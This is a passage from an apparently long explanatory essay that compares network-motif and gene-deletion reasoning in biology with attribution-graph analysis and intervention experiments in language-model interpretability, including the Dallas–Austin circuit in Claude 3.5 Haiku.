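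Comparing the graph with the second or third null model doesn't show whether the loops are useful. Even if the graph were a working machine, it would not look unusual compared with the third model. A researcher has to decide which properties the network would have had anyway, keep those and randomise the rest. That decision requires knowledge of how the network came about.

The Z score also depends on the size of the network. A row of 200 nodes has 198 loops, but the random forward graphs still have only about 10, so the score doubles to nearly 60 although the wiring rule is the same. Milo and colleagues noticed the same effect in real networks, and it explains part of the chip's score of 285. Comparing Z scores from networks of different sizes therefore doesn't show which network has the stronger pattern.

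### Motifs as by-products of growth

Gene networks have no simple geometry, but they grew over time, and how a network grows can affect how often a pattern appears. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also grew networks by preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges. The feedforward loop was significantly over-represented when edges ran from older nodes to newer ones, and significantly under-represented when edges ran in random directions. Someone who knew only the counts might have concluded that evolution had favoured the loop in one network and disfavoured it in the other.

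Cells also gain genes by copying existing ones. Suppose a transcription factor X regulates itself, as half of the factors in the *E. coli* data do, and also regulates an operon Z. If the cell's descendants acquire a second copy of the gene, X′, then X and X′ regulate each other and both regulate Z. If a mutation then removes the edge from X′ to X, a feedforward loop from X to Z through X′ remains.

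In 2006 Ricard Solé and Sergi Valverde suggested that motifs might be "spandrels". A spandrel is the roughly triangular space between two neighbouring arches, which appears whenever arches are built side by side, whether or not anyone has a use for it. On this view, motifs are a by-product of the copying and rewiring of genes. Zimmer's *If our genes are wired like circuits* describes a Dutch team that asked whether feedforward loops could become abundant in a simulated genome even if selection didn't favour them. The team concluded in "Feed Forward Loop Circuits as a Side Effect of Genome Evolution" that the loops could.

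Milo and colleagues had pointed out that the loops in *E. coli* and yeast occur in gene systems that don't share a common origin. This rules out repeated copying of one original loop, but each loop could still have arisen separately through the copying of a single gene. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues proposed a better test, which is to check whether very different organisms tend to control the same protein with the same motif. If they did, that would strengthen the case for selection.

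Knabe, Nehaniv and Schilstra (2008), in *Do Motifs Reflect Evolved Function?*, tested the link between motifs and function in simulated evolution, where they could choose the function. They evolved 80 gene networks to perform one task and another 80 to perform that task and a second one. Motifs differed more within each group than between the groups. If function determined the motifs, networks with the same task should have had similar ones.

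Individual networks did contain significantly over-represented motifs. To test whether these mattered, the team removed one edge from a network's most significant motif and measured how much worse the network performed. On average, this did about as much damage as removing an edge chosen from anywhere in the network. The result comes from an abstract model of gene regulation and may not hold for bacteria, but it shows that selection for a function can produce working networks whose significant motifs are no more important than the rest of the wiring.

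### Stricter comparisons in brain networks

Neuroscientists still use edge swaps widely. In *CeDNe*, a study of the *C. elegans* nervous system, every three-neuron pattern tested was significantly more or less common than in 50 edge-swapped networks. When every pattern is significant, the test mostly shows that the worm's neurons aren't connected at random, which was already expected.

Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, calls an analysis circular if it tests a new idea in a way that almost always confirms it. This happens when the null model leaves out a known property that already accounts for the new one. His example is a constructed brain network with a "controllable core", a group of regions that need little stimulation to activate. The core scored 3.02 on a measure of its strength, significantly higher than the median of 2.72 in null networks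 that kept only each region's number of connections. But when Rubinov also kept the network's known clusters, the median rose to 3.00 and the difference disappeared, because the core was a consequence of the clusters.

Rubinov examined studies from ten journals over five years and judged that 56% contained at least one circular analysis. He extrapolated this to a rough estimate of more than 3,000 studies in a decade. He also lists "motifs" among the misleading terms, because it literally means repeated patterns of connections but also suggests units of computation.

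Two recent studies of the fly found that changing the null model can change the result of an experiment on behaviour or learning, not only a count of wiring patterns. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained two artificial networks to detect the direction of a moving edge, one with the wiring of the fly's visual system and one with random wiring. After five training steps, the fly network had an error of 0.514 and the random one 0.698. However, both had started from settings previously trained on the fly's wiring. When Dhiman started both from the same random settings, the gap in error vanished. The fly network was still slightly less active, a possible sign of greater efficiency, but this difference also vanished when each neuron in the random network had as many connections as it did in the fly network.

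The last comparison is weaker than it looks. Dhiman made about 0.17 swaps per edge, and each swap moves two edges, so at least two thirds of the fly's wiring stayed in place. We could expect a network that keeps so much of the fly's wiring to perform like the original. The first correction used fully random wiring, so it doesn't have this problem.

A null model can also add connections that affect performance. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, simulated creatures that used a simplified fly brain to search for food. After 600 generations of evolution, creatures with randomised wiring did better than those with the fly's wiring. In the fly's wiring, only 0.012% of the output from smell neurons went straight to the neurons that drive movement. Standard randomisation, including edge swaps, raised this to more than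 10%, and the shortcut helped the creatures find food.

Park then randomised only the wiring in the brain's interior, leaving the connections from the senses and to the motor neurons unchanged. The average difference in performance from the fly's wiring became too small to matter, by a limit set before that test. Adding the shortcut to the fly's own wiring improved its performance in all ten runs, but rewiring the same connections without creating a shortcut did not. The randomised wiring's lead over the fly's emerged only late in evolution. Park detected no difference between the fly's wiring and any of the randomised versions in performance averaged over the whole run, which was the main planned measure for that comparison.

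Researchers can also use several null models to find the level at which a property arises. *Necessary conditions for a self-reading loop* (2026) examines how long a signal moving at random along the fly's connections stays within a certain set of neurons. A null model that kept the number of synapses between every two cell types, but shuffled which individual neurons carried them, reproduced all the values for that set, while cruder null models did not. The property therefore depends on the wiring between cell types and doesn't require a particular arrangement of individual neurons.

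### Feedforward loops in language models

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that one feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku often influences another through several paths of different lengths, and they compared this to Alon's coherent feedforward loop. The loop in the Dallas graph is coherent because all three of its edges are positive. The comparison is about the shape of the wiring, and they didn't count loops or argue from the frequency of loops.

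A 2026 forum post, which the site's moderators rejected, applied motif analysis to 99 attribution graphs and found an excess of feedforward loops in every one, with a mean Z score of 25.7. That mean is close to the score for the row of 100 nodes, whose loops have no function.

The post's results also don't fit its description of the null model, in which all edges point forwards through the layers. The post reports that cycles are rarer than chance, but neither the real graphs nor graphs randomised in this way contain any. It also reports an excess of both open chains and feedforward loops, but if each node keeps its number of edges and there are no cycles, every additional loop means one fewer open chain. Both results would make sense if the randomised graphs contained backward edges. In the row of 100 nodes, allowing backward edges changed the score from undefined to about 70.

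Even with a correct null model, the transformer's design might explain the feedforward loops. If each layer of a network passed its output only to the next layer, an attribution graph could not contain a feedforward loop, because the direct edge from X to Z has to skip the layer that contains Y. Even before training, a transformer's residual stream carries each layer's output to all later layers, so a chain from X through Y to Z can easily have a direct edge from X to Z as well.

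Position in the text probably affects the wiring much as distance does in the worm. Only attention heads connect features at different tokens, so the graph will tend to have dense groups of features at single tokens, which contain many triangles. A fairer null model would swap edges only if they connect the same two layers and the same two token positions. Researchers could then test whether the graphs contain more loops than the architecture and the text would produce anyway.

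Which pattern is most over-represented also depends on how the graph is drawn. In the post's comparison, the same model was graphed on 21 prompts with both kinds of transcoder. The feedforward loop was the most over-represented pattern in all the per-layer graphs, but open chains narrowly led in 13 of the cross-layer graphs.

If loops were more common than a better null model predicts, that would be a reason to investigate them, but it wouldn't show what any one of them does. For example, counting the other loops in the graph wouldn't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku needs both routes in the loop from Dallas to Austin.

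## Can wiring alone tell us what a circuit does?

Alon's group counted feedforward loops, but they also predicted how a single loop should behave and tested the prediction in living bacteria. Their result is the best case for reading a function from a wiring pattern, but the prediction also depended on facts that the diagram leaves out.

### How a loop ignores brief signals

In one kind of loop, X activates Y, and X and Y both activate Z. If Z needs both activators, the arrangement is called an AND gate. A signal activates X almost at once, but the cell has to build up enough Y before it can make Z. If the signal ends too soon, the cell makes no Z.

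A simple model gives the length of the delay. While the signal is on, the cell makes Y at a constant rate *b* and loses it at a rate *a* times the amount present, so the amount *y* changes at the rate

d*y*/d*t* = *b* − *ay*.

The amount levels off when production equals loss, at *Y* = *b*/*a*. Starting from nothing, the amount at time *t* is

*y*(*t*) = *Y*(1 − e<sup>−*at*</sup>).

Production of Z starts at the time *T* when *y* reaches a threshold *K*. Setting *y*(*T*) = *K* and solving for *T* gives

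*T* = (1/*a*) ln(1 / (1 − *K*/*Y*)).

*Detection of persistent signals and its relation to coherent feed-forward loops* (Chou, 2018) uses *a* = 0.2, *K* = 0.5 and *Y* = 1, which gives a delay of *T* = 5 × ln 2 ≈ 3.5. A signal that lasts 3 units of time raises *y* only to 0.45, which is below *K*, so Z is not produced. If the signal lasts 40 units, production of Z starts after about 3.5 units and continues until the signal ends. Production then stops immediately, however much Y is left, because Z also needs X.

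Chou also explains why waiting makes sense. If a signal lasts either 10 or 40 units of time, the two possibilities look the same for the first 10 units, so only what happens afterwards can tell them apart. Chou shows that, for long signals and under suitable conditions, the loop's output approximates a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another.

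However, the loop responds to the amount of Y, not directly to the length of the signal. If a second 3-unit pulse began one unit after the first ended, some Y would remain, and production of Z would start about 1.2 units into the second pulse.

In *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element in transcription networks*, Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon tested the prediction in *E. coli*. The Biocircuits online course chapter *Analysis of feedforward loops* explains the experiment. The team compared the arabinose system, which is a feedforward loop, with the lactose system, in which they had disabled the second regulator so that the signal acted directly. Both systems respond to the signal molecule cyclic AMP. When the team added it, the lactose genes responded immediately, but the arabinose genes took about 20 minutes. When the team removed it, both systems began to shut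 down without a delay. When the bacteria move between growth conditions, brief, misleading pulses of cyclic AMP last about as long as the arabinose delay, so the loop could plausibly be useful for filtering them out.

### The same drawing with other numbers

Now suppose that either X or Y is enough to activate Z, which makes an OR gate. The arrows are the same as before, but production of Z starts as soon as the signal arrives. When the signal ends, the remaining Y keeps production going until it has decayed to the threshold, which takes

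*T* = (1/*a*) ln(*Y*/*K*).

The loop now filters out brief interruptions of a signal instead of brief signals. *E. coli* uses this kind of loop to build its flagella, the rotating filaments it swims with. After the signal stops, the flagella genes stay active for about an hour, roughly as long as the cell takes to build a complete flagellar motor. Bacteria without the gene for Y lose this delay.

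The delay depends as much on the threshold as on the gate. The delays below use *a* = 0.2 and *Y* = 1, as in Chou's example.

| Threshold *K* | AND gate: delay in switching on | OR gate: delay in switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | never switches on | 0 |

The same wiring diagram therefore describes a loop that filters out brief signals, a loop that keeps responding through brief gaps in a signal, and a loop that never responds.

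Many drawings also leave out the signs of the arrows. In *Structure and function of the feed-forward loop network motif*, Mangan and Alon distinguish eight types of loop, because each of the three arrows can be positive or negative. In data presented by Biocircuits, all three arrows are positive in about 46% of the loops in *E. coli*, and Y represses Z in about 37%. In the second type, X switches Z on and Y later turns it down, so Z can produce a pulse or reach its final level unusually fast. When biologists count both types as "the feedforward loop", they combine circuits that delay a response with circuits that speed it up.

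Even knowing the type of gate isn't enough to predict the circuit's behaviour. In *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits*, Yang, Rousseau and colleagues (2026) modelled how strongly X and Y bind to DNA and varied these strengths over a wide range. Over much of the range, the AND gate delayed switching on, as the simple model predicts. In some regions it hardly delayed switching on or off, and at certain extreme values it delayed only switching off. The OR gate had sizable delays only when the binding strengths were very unequal.

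The wiring did impose one limit. Yang and colleagues proved for their model that when the signal changes suddenly, a loop with three positive arrows never responds faster on average than a gene without the extra route through Y. The proof doesn't cover gradual changes, and when they changed the signal slowly, a loop whose output allows only one activator to bind at a time switched on faster than the simpler circuit.

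### Five versions of the bi-fan

Another common motif, the bi-fan, has two regulators that each control the same two targets. Modellers have compared five versions of it, based on examples in baker's yeast. They used about 30 differential equations to describe how the cell copies the genes and makes the proteins, and tried steady signals, hour-long pulses in both regulators at once, and pulses in one regulator after the other.

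The modellers found no behaviour characteristic of the bi-fan. One version passed its two inputs on as its two outputs. The same four positive arrows acted as an AND gate when the modellers assumed that a target needed both regulators, and as an OR gate when they assumed that either was enough. In another version, a regulator could help or block a target, depending on which regulator reached the DNA first.

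The result is weaker evidence against wiring diagrams than it may seem, because several of the versions differed in the signs of their arrows, which a diagram can show. Signs would not distinguish the AND and OR versions, though, and these behaved in opposite ways when only one of the two regulators was present.

### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

Neuroscientists know the wiring of one small circuit well. It drives the pyloric rhythm, in which neurons that control muscles in a lobster's stomach fire in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simplified this circuit to three model neurons with seven connections, all inhibitory. They used five or six versions of each neuron, with different electrical properties, and five or six possible strengths for each connection. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits.

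In 4,047,375 of the circuits, or 20%, the neurons fired in the right order. The team then compared these rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters, using measures such as the length of each burst. Only 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, fell within the normal range on all 15 measures. So most circuits with this wiring diagram didn't produce the rhythm it is known for. Some circuits had connections of identical strength but different neurons, and their rhythms differed greatly. In one of these, two neurons were silent, and in another the neurons fired in the wrong order.

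The circuits that worked had little in common. Prinz and colleagues show two that produce nearly the same rhythm, although every plotted property differs at least threefold between them. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce a normal rhythm with suitable connections. For six of the seven connections, the working circuits covered the whole range of strengths, including zero, so each of these six was missing from some working circuits.

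The exception was the connection from the LP neuron to the PY neuron. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens, on a scale that ran up to 100, in only 0.1% of the working circuits. This connection is also weak in real lobsters. The simulations therefore showed that the circuit needs this connection to be weak, but an ordinary diagram would not include such a limit on the strength of an arrow.

A later study suggests that the properties of individual neurons may matter more than the connections between them. In *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) built 100 models of the same circuit that had similar rhythms but very different settings. They randomly changed either the neurons' electrical properties or the strengths of the connections, by up to 100%, and checked whether the rhythm persisted. In all 100 models,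 changing the neurons disrupted the rhythm more easily than changing the connections. The neurons had 27 settings and the connections only seven, so some of the difference could come from the number of settings changed at once. Even so, a diagram that draws each neuron as a plain circle leaves out properties that the rhythm depends on heavily.

### Functions that need a particular wiring

Some functions are possible only with certain wirings. The best-studied example is adaptation, which lets a bacterium return to its earlier tumbling rate while a repellent is still present.

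In 2009 Wenzhe Ma, Chao Tang and colleagues searched all networks of three enzymes for ones that can adapt. Each enzyme could activate, inhibit or have no effect on itself and each of the other two. That makes nine possible links with three options each, or 3⁹ = 19,683 networks. Excluding the 3,645 with no path from the input to the output leaves 16,038. The team tried 10,000 sets of parameters for each network and found that only 395 networks adapted robustly.

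All 395 networks contained at least one of two core designs. One is a negative feedback loop with an extra enzyme that acts as a buffer. The other is a feedforward loop in which the two routes have opposite signs and the indirect route cancels the direct one in proportion.

A simple example of the feedforward design shows why the wiring isn't enough. Let X activate both Y and Z, and let Y reduce Z. Suppose Y's level, *y*, slowly comes to equal X's level, *x*, while Z's level quickly follows *x*/*y*. When *x* doubles from 1 to 2, Z jumps from 1 to 2, then returns to 1 as Y catches up. Now suppose Z follows *x*/(1 + *y*) instead, so that Y is less effective at low levels. The arrows and signs are unchanged and Z still pulses, but the circuit no longer adapts fully, because Z starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.67.

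Bacterial chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim towards or away from chemicals, uses the feedback design. *E. coli* detects chemicals with receptors on its surface, and the more active they are, the more often the bacterium tumbles. One enzyme makes the receptors more active by attaching small chemical tags called methyl groups. Another enzyme removes the tags. In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler analysed a model in which the first enzyme works at a constant rate *r* and the second removes tags only from active receptors. If *m* is the number of tags and *A* is the receptors' activity, then

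d*m*/d*t* = *r* − *cA*,

where *c* measures how fast the second enzyme works. The number of tags stops changing only when *A* = *r*/*c*, whatever the level of the chemical outside. With *r* = 1 and *c* = 4, for example, activity always returns to 0.25. This is integral feedback, with the tags storing the accumulated error.

If the amount of the first enzyme doubles, activity settles at 0.5 instead of 0.25, but it still returns to that level after every disturbance. Alon, Leibler and others confirmed this pattern in 1999 by changing the amounts of the proteins in living bacteria. The usual tumbling rate and the adaptation time varied widely, but the bacteria still returned to their earlier rate after a stimulus.

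In this case the architecture explains the behaviour better than any particular set of numbers. But part of that architecture is that the second enzyme acts only on *active* receptors. If it removed tags from all receptors equally, the number of tags would settle at a fixed value and the activity would stay at whatever level the chemical had caused. A diagram with a single arrow from the enzyme to "receptor" would look the same in both cases. A process description in SBGN, which draws active and inactive receptors separately, would show the difference.

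These results support inferring wiring from function more than inferring function from wiring. If a three-enzyme network adapts robustly, it probably contains one of the two core designs. But a biologist who finds one of those designs in a diagram still has to check whether the network adapts.

### A loop without a delay

The feedforward loop in the Dallas graph has the same shape and signs as the one in the arabinose system, but it can't filter out brief signals. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* attributes the biological loop's main behaviours to the logic at its output and the difference in delay between its two routes. A single pass through a transformer has no such difference in delay. The model computes the Dallas feature once, and its contribution stays in the residual stream, so it can't switch off partway through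 the pass. Later layers compute the Texas feature, and the "say Austin" features then read both contributions together.

The question about logic does apply to attribution graphs. In an invented example, a "say Austin" feature receives 2 directly from Dallas and 3 from Texas, and is active only if its total input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, either input is enough, as in an OR gate, but if it is 4, the feature needs both, as in an AND gate. The attribution graph would show edges of 2 and 3 in both cases, although cutting one of them would switch the feature off only in the second. Interpretability researchers can look up the threshold in the transcoder, whereas biologists have to measure it, but published diagrams don't usually show it.

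A model that writes a long answer makes many passes, and each word it writes can affect the next. Something like a biological delay could arise across those passes. An attribution graph covers only one output token, so it wouldn't show such a delay.

Recurrent neural networks are closer to cells in this respect, because they process a sequence step by step and feed their internal state back in at each step. In these networks, path length corresponds to time. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation in Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks to average groups of noisy inputs over five time steps. An input that arrives two steps before the end passes through four connections to reach the output, and one that arrives at the last step passes through two. When they supplied real signals only at every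 other step, the expected grouping of inputs appeared in paths of two, four and six connections, and disappeared from paths of three and five.

Sharma and colleagues also asked whether the connections alone reveal what a network has learned. The weights between the hidden units had a correlation of only 0.24 with the ideal pattern of influence from inputs to outputs. The total influence along all paths from input to output had a correlation of 0.99. On a task that required multiplication, which simple sums can't fully describe, the correlation was 0.92 for the total influence and 0.03 for the hidden weights.

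The first figure makes the weights look less organised than they are, because hidden units have no natural order and even a neatly organised network would score badly if someone shuffled its units. The better result also depends on the strength and sign of every connection, so it isn't evidence that a wiring diagram without them would be enough. But it does show that following whole paths can reveal a pattern that is hard to see in the individual connections. The influence scores that researchers use to prune attribution graphs add up paths in a similar way.

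### The part that attention decides

An attribution graph leaves out one kind of logic altogether. An attention head decides how much to take from an earlier word by calculating a score for it. If we ignore reconstruction errors and rescaling, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ*w*ᵢⱼ.

Here *p*ᵢ is the activation of a feature at the current word, *q*ⱼ is the activation of a feature at the earlier word, and *w*ᵢⱼ is a number fixed by the head's weights. In the Aunt Sally prompt, a feature for "Aunt" might have an activation of 3 at the current word, and a feature for names that follow "Aunt" might have an activation of 2 at "Sally". If *w*ᵢⱼ is 0.5, this pair adds 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing.

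This is a kind of AND gate, because the contribution needs both features. No edge from a single feature can represent it, so the graph can't show why the head attended to "Sally". In the multiple-choice question about the Second World War, the choice between the options is a calculation of this kind.

Suppressed features, such as the "can't answer" features, are missing for a different reason. An attribution graph shows a single run, so it leaves out features that are inactive in that run. A map of gene regulation includes repressed genes because it shows the interactions that are possible in the cell. Including all inactive features in an attribution graph isn't practical, because nearly all of a transcoder's features are inactive on any one prompt.

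### Adding attention to the graph

In 2025 Harish Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to trace attention scores, which the earlier graphs took as given, back to pairs of features. In a case like Aunt Sally, the method can show that a head attended to the name because features for an aunt or uncle at the current word matched features for an aunt's or uncle's name. In multiple-choice questions, they found that heads attended to the right option partly because features there marked it as the correct answer. This explains how the model selected the option, but a researcher still has to trace how the model marked it as correct.

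OpenMOSS, a Chinese research group, replaces the attention heads as well as the MLPs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that anyone can make these graphs on Neuronpedia for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Each graph has an extra type of node for units of attention. When a user selects one, the site lists the features that contributed most to its attention, singly and in pairs. The announcement includes a version of the Dallas graph with these nodes, so a reader can see which features led the model to move information from one word to another. Lin and colleagues give no figures for how much of the original model's attention the new nodes reproduce.

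An explanation of one attention score also only partly explains how much attention a word receives, because that depends on the other words' scores too. A head turns its scores into shares that add up to 1, in proportion to e<sup>score</sup>. If Dallas has a score of 2, Houston has a score of 1, and the other words' shares are negligible, Dallas receives 73% of the attention and Houston 27%. Lowering Dallas's score to 0 reverses the shares. A list of the features behind Dallas's score would not show that Houston would then receive most of the attention, so a researcher would have to trace the other words' scores as well.

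Another approach is to make the wiring simpler. OpenAI trained a small model on Python code so that most of its weights are zero, which leaves far fewer connections to examine. Lin and colleagues describe a project by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim to work out what individual connections in this model do. To study a connection, they set its weight to zero, run the model on many pieces of code and measure how much its predictions change. They then look at the code where the change was large, small or in between. They aim to write a short program for each connection that predicts when it matters. They know the exact strength of every connection, but they still have to run the model to find out when each one has an effect.

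## What do interventions on a circuit prove?

Setting a weight to zero to see what it does is much like deleting a gene. If a diagram of a cell has an arrow from gene A to gene B, deleting A should change how much of B's product the cell makes. When it does, the biologist has evidence that A affects B, which a correlation between the two could not provide. But a deletion is only half of Craver's mutual manipulability test, and its result is easy to misread, especially when the deletion has no visible effect.

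### Why a deletion may have no effect

Only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017, *Genetic compensation*). *Inferring modulators of genetic interactions with epistatic nested effects models* treats the large number of non-essential genes as a sign of redundancy. Two genes are redundant if either can do the job alone, so deleting one has no visible effect even though the cell was using it. Some non-essential genes may instead do little in a laboratory dish but matter in the wild. A single deletion therefore can't distinguish a gene with a backup from one the cell doesn't currently need.

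A cell may also compensate for the loss of a gene. Mice without *Rpl22*, a gene for part of the ribosome, make proteins normally. The RPL22 protein usually represses a closely related gene, which becomes more active when RPL22 is missing and compensates for its absence. Normal protein production in these mutants therefore doesn't rule out a role for *Rpl22* in normal mice.

The result can even depend on how biologists remove the gene. A knockout disables a gene by changing its DNA, while a knockdown can leave the DNA alone and reduce the working RNA or protein. In zebrafish, knocking down *egfl7* causes severe blood vessel defects, but most fish with a mutated *egfl7* look normal. To test whether the knockdown chemical was toxic, researchers injected it into the mutants, which had no working *egfl7* for it to suppress. They saw few or no defects, which ruled out toxicity. The mutants also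 made more of some related proteins, the Emilins, and the knockdown fish did not. A biologist who studied only the mutants would have concluded that blood vessels don't need *egfl7*.

### Deleting two genes

Biologists can look for a backup by deleting two genes at once, but they need to know what to expect if the genes don't interact. In an invented example, yeast grows at 0.8 times the normal rate without gene A and at 0.7 times without gene B. Yeast geneticists typically multiply the rates, as *TheCellMap.org* explains, which predicts a rate of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for yeast without either gene. Adding the two losses would predict 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, but multiplying assumes that losing B removes 30% of whatever growth remains without A. If the observed rate differs from the prediction, the genes show epistasis, also called a genetic interaction.

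| Observed growth without A or B | Difference from 0.56 (multiplying) | Difference from 0.50 (adding losses) | Possible interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +0.14 | +0.20 | A makes no difference once B is gone, perhaps because both serve the same pathway |
| 0.56 | 0 | +0.06 | no interaction, if multiplying is right |
| 0.50 | −0.06 | 0 | no interaction, if adding is right |
| 0 | −0.56 | −0.50 | the cell can lose either gene but not both |

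The first row is an example of epistasis in its original sense. William Bateson used the word for one mutation masking another, and Ronald Fisher later widened it to any unexpected combination, as *A high-resolution gene expression atlas of epistasis between gene-specific transcription factors* recounts. In the second and third rows, whether the genes interact depends on the rule for combining the mutations' effects, because a genetic interaction, like a network motif, is a departure from a chosen null model. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* recommends a rule under which most pairs of mutations don't interact.

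The clearest sign of redundancy is synthetic lethality, which *Genetic interaction networks* defines as two mutations that a cell can survive separately but not together. Suppose yeast grows at the full rate when it lacks only gene A or only gene B, but dies when it lacks both. Someone who made only the single deletions might leave both genes off the diagram. To find such pairs, three laboratories mapped about 23 million pairs of yeast genes, according to *mSphere of Influence*.

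### The Donkey Kong transistor

A deletion with a clear effect can also mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) took up Lazebnik's idea of the radio and applied neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had reconstructed all 3,510 of its transistors and their connections from microscope images, so a simulation of the chip could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

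Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. Each of the remaining 385 was necessary for only one or two of the games.

Jonas and Kording consider it grossly misleading to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" just because Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs it. The transistor does something simple, such as helping to add two binary digits, and a fourth game might depend on it too. Deleting the transistor shows that Donkey Kong won't start without it, but the name also implies that the transistor's function is specific to Donkey Kong, which the deletion didn't test.

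"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation at every step, instead of running a whole game, which uses too many functions at once. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here because they can prompt a model for one fact or one sum, though they can still mislabel the parts they find. Suppressing a group of features may stop a model from answering "Austin", but that alone doesn't show that the features stand for Texas.

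### Suppressing Dallas and swapping Texas

Lindsey and colleagues tested the Dallas graph by suppressing one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They had chosen the groups and labels before they measured any effects, so they couldn't adjust either to fit the results. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The graph had predicted this separation between the two routes.

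The model's answers also changed in sensible ways. Without "Dallas", it named the capitals of other states, and without "say a capital", it completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

Lindsey and colleagues also replaced Texas with another state. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Oakland is", they found a group of California features in the position that the Texas features had occupied. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention. They suggest this is because such features fit less naturally into a circuit that was processing states.

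The swap is stronger evidence than the suppression. Damage to any of many parts of a model could spoil its answer, but few changes would make the model name the capital of another chosen state. A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas and Austin would have no separate step for the state, so exchanging the state should not have worked. The swap doesn't show how much the answer normally depends on Texas, because the graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to "say Austin", and a strong enough activation of California could override that shortcut.

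### Which results could have been different?

Some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments was almost certain in advance. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, and changing its output at each of them could count the same effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues use "constrained patching", in which they choose a range of layers, calculate the MLP outputs there with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at those values. MLPs after the range respond normally, while the attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

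Within the range, the change can affect a target feature only by the direct route that the graph already describes, so the feature must change by exactly the amount the graph gives. Ameisen and colleagues say that even beyond the range, the experiments are nearly guaranteed to confirm direct effects, because the attention patterns are frozen in both the graph and the experiment.

In the chain from Dallas through Texas to "say Austin" and the answer, the drop in the Texas features was therefore nearly guaranteed. The effects further along the chain do test the graph, because the original model might not pass the change on as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues so treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence. By that standard, the output "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence for the graph than the drop in the Texas features.

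Several of the researchers' choices also made success more likely. They usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether other groups became more or less active. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

They also chose the strength of each intervention. Setting features to zero often didn't change the answer, so they set the features to negative multiples of their original values. A feature's activity is never negative in normal use, so this puts the model in a state that it wouldn't reach by itself. Geneticists can't do the equivalent, because the amount of a protein in a cell can't go below zero. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that negative values are needed because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

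The strength of an intervention can determine its result. The 18-layer test model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and one feature promotes an A as the second letter of the completion. Reversing the feature's activity had only a minor effect on the answer, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a clear effect. Depending on which experiment they saw, a reader could conclude that the feature was unimportant or essential.

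For the addition problem 36 + 59, the graph has one route that handles the last digits and another that estimates the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph implied, and the 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give a last digit of 2, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which digit would change, but the explanation for the new digit failed in the second test.

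### Predicting the size of an effect

In a wider test, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature from the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. Influence in the graph had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing a feature. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs had a large influence and no measured effect, or the reverse. This is good support for using the graphs to decide what to test. However, the influence scores have no signs, so the comparison ignored them, and a graph that often confused excitation with inhibition could still have scored well. The case studies check the direction of effects but not their exact size.

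A harder test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change in both models and measured how closely the effects matched at each later layer. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. One layer later, the similarity was about 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The squared error was about 0.4 times the squared size of the original model's change, as expected for two changes of equal size with that similarity (2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4).

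The errors compound over later layers. The sizes of the changes diverge even more than their directions, perhaps because the local replacement model keeps the original model's rescaling factors fixed. These measurements come from the small 18-layer model, where the similarity one layer later was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8.

Larger transcoders reproduced the original model's outputs better but did slightly worse on some of these comparisons, so matching the outputs more closely doesn't guarantee a closer match to the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. This fits the Dallas results, because a description with poor detailed predictions can still pass a test that measures only whether a whole group of features goes up or down.

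### When other parts make up for the loss

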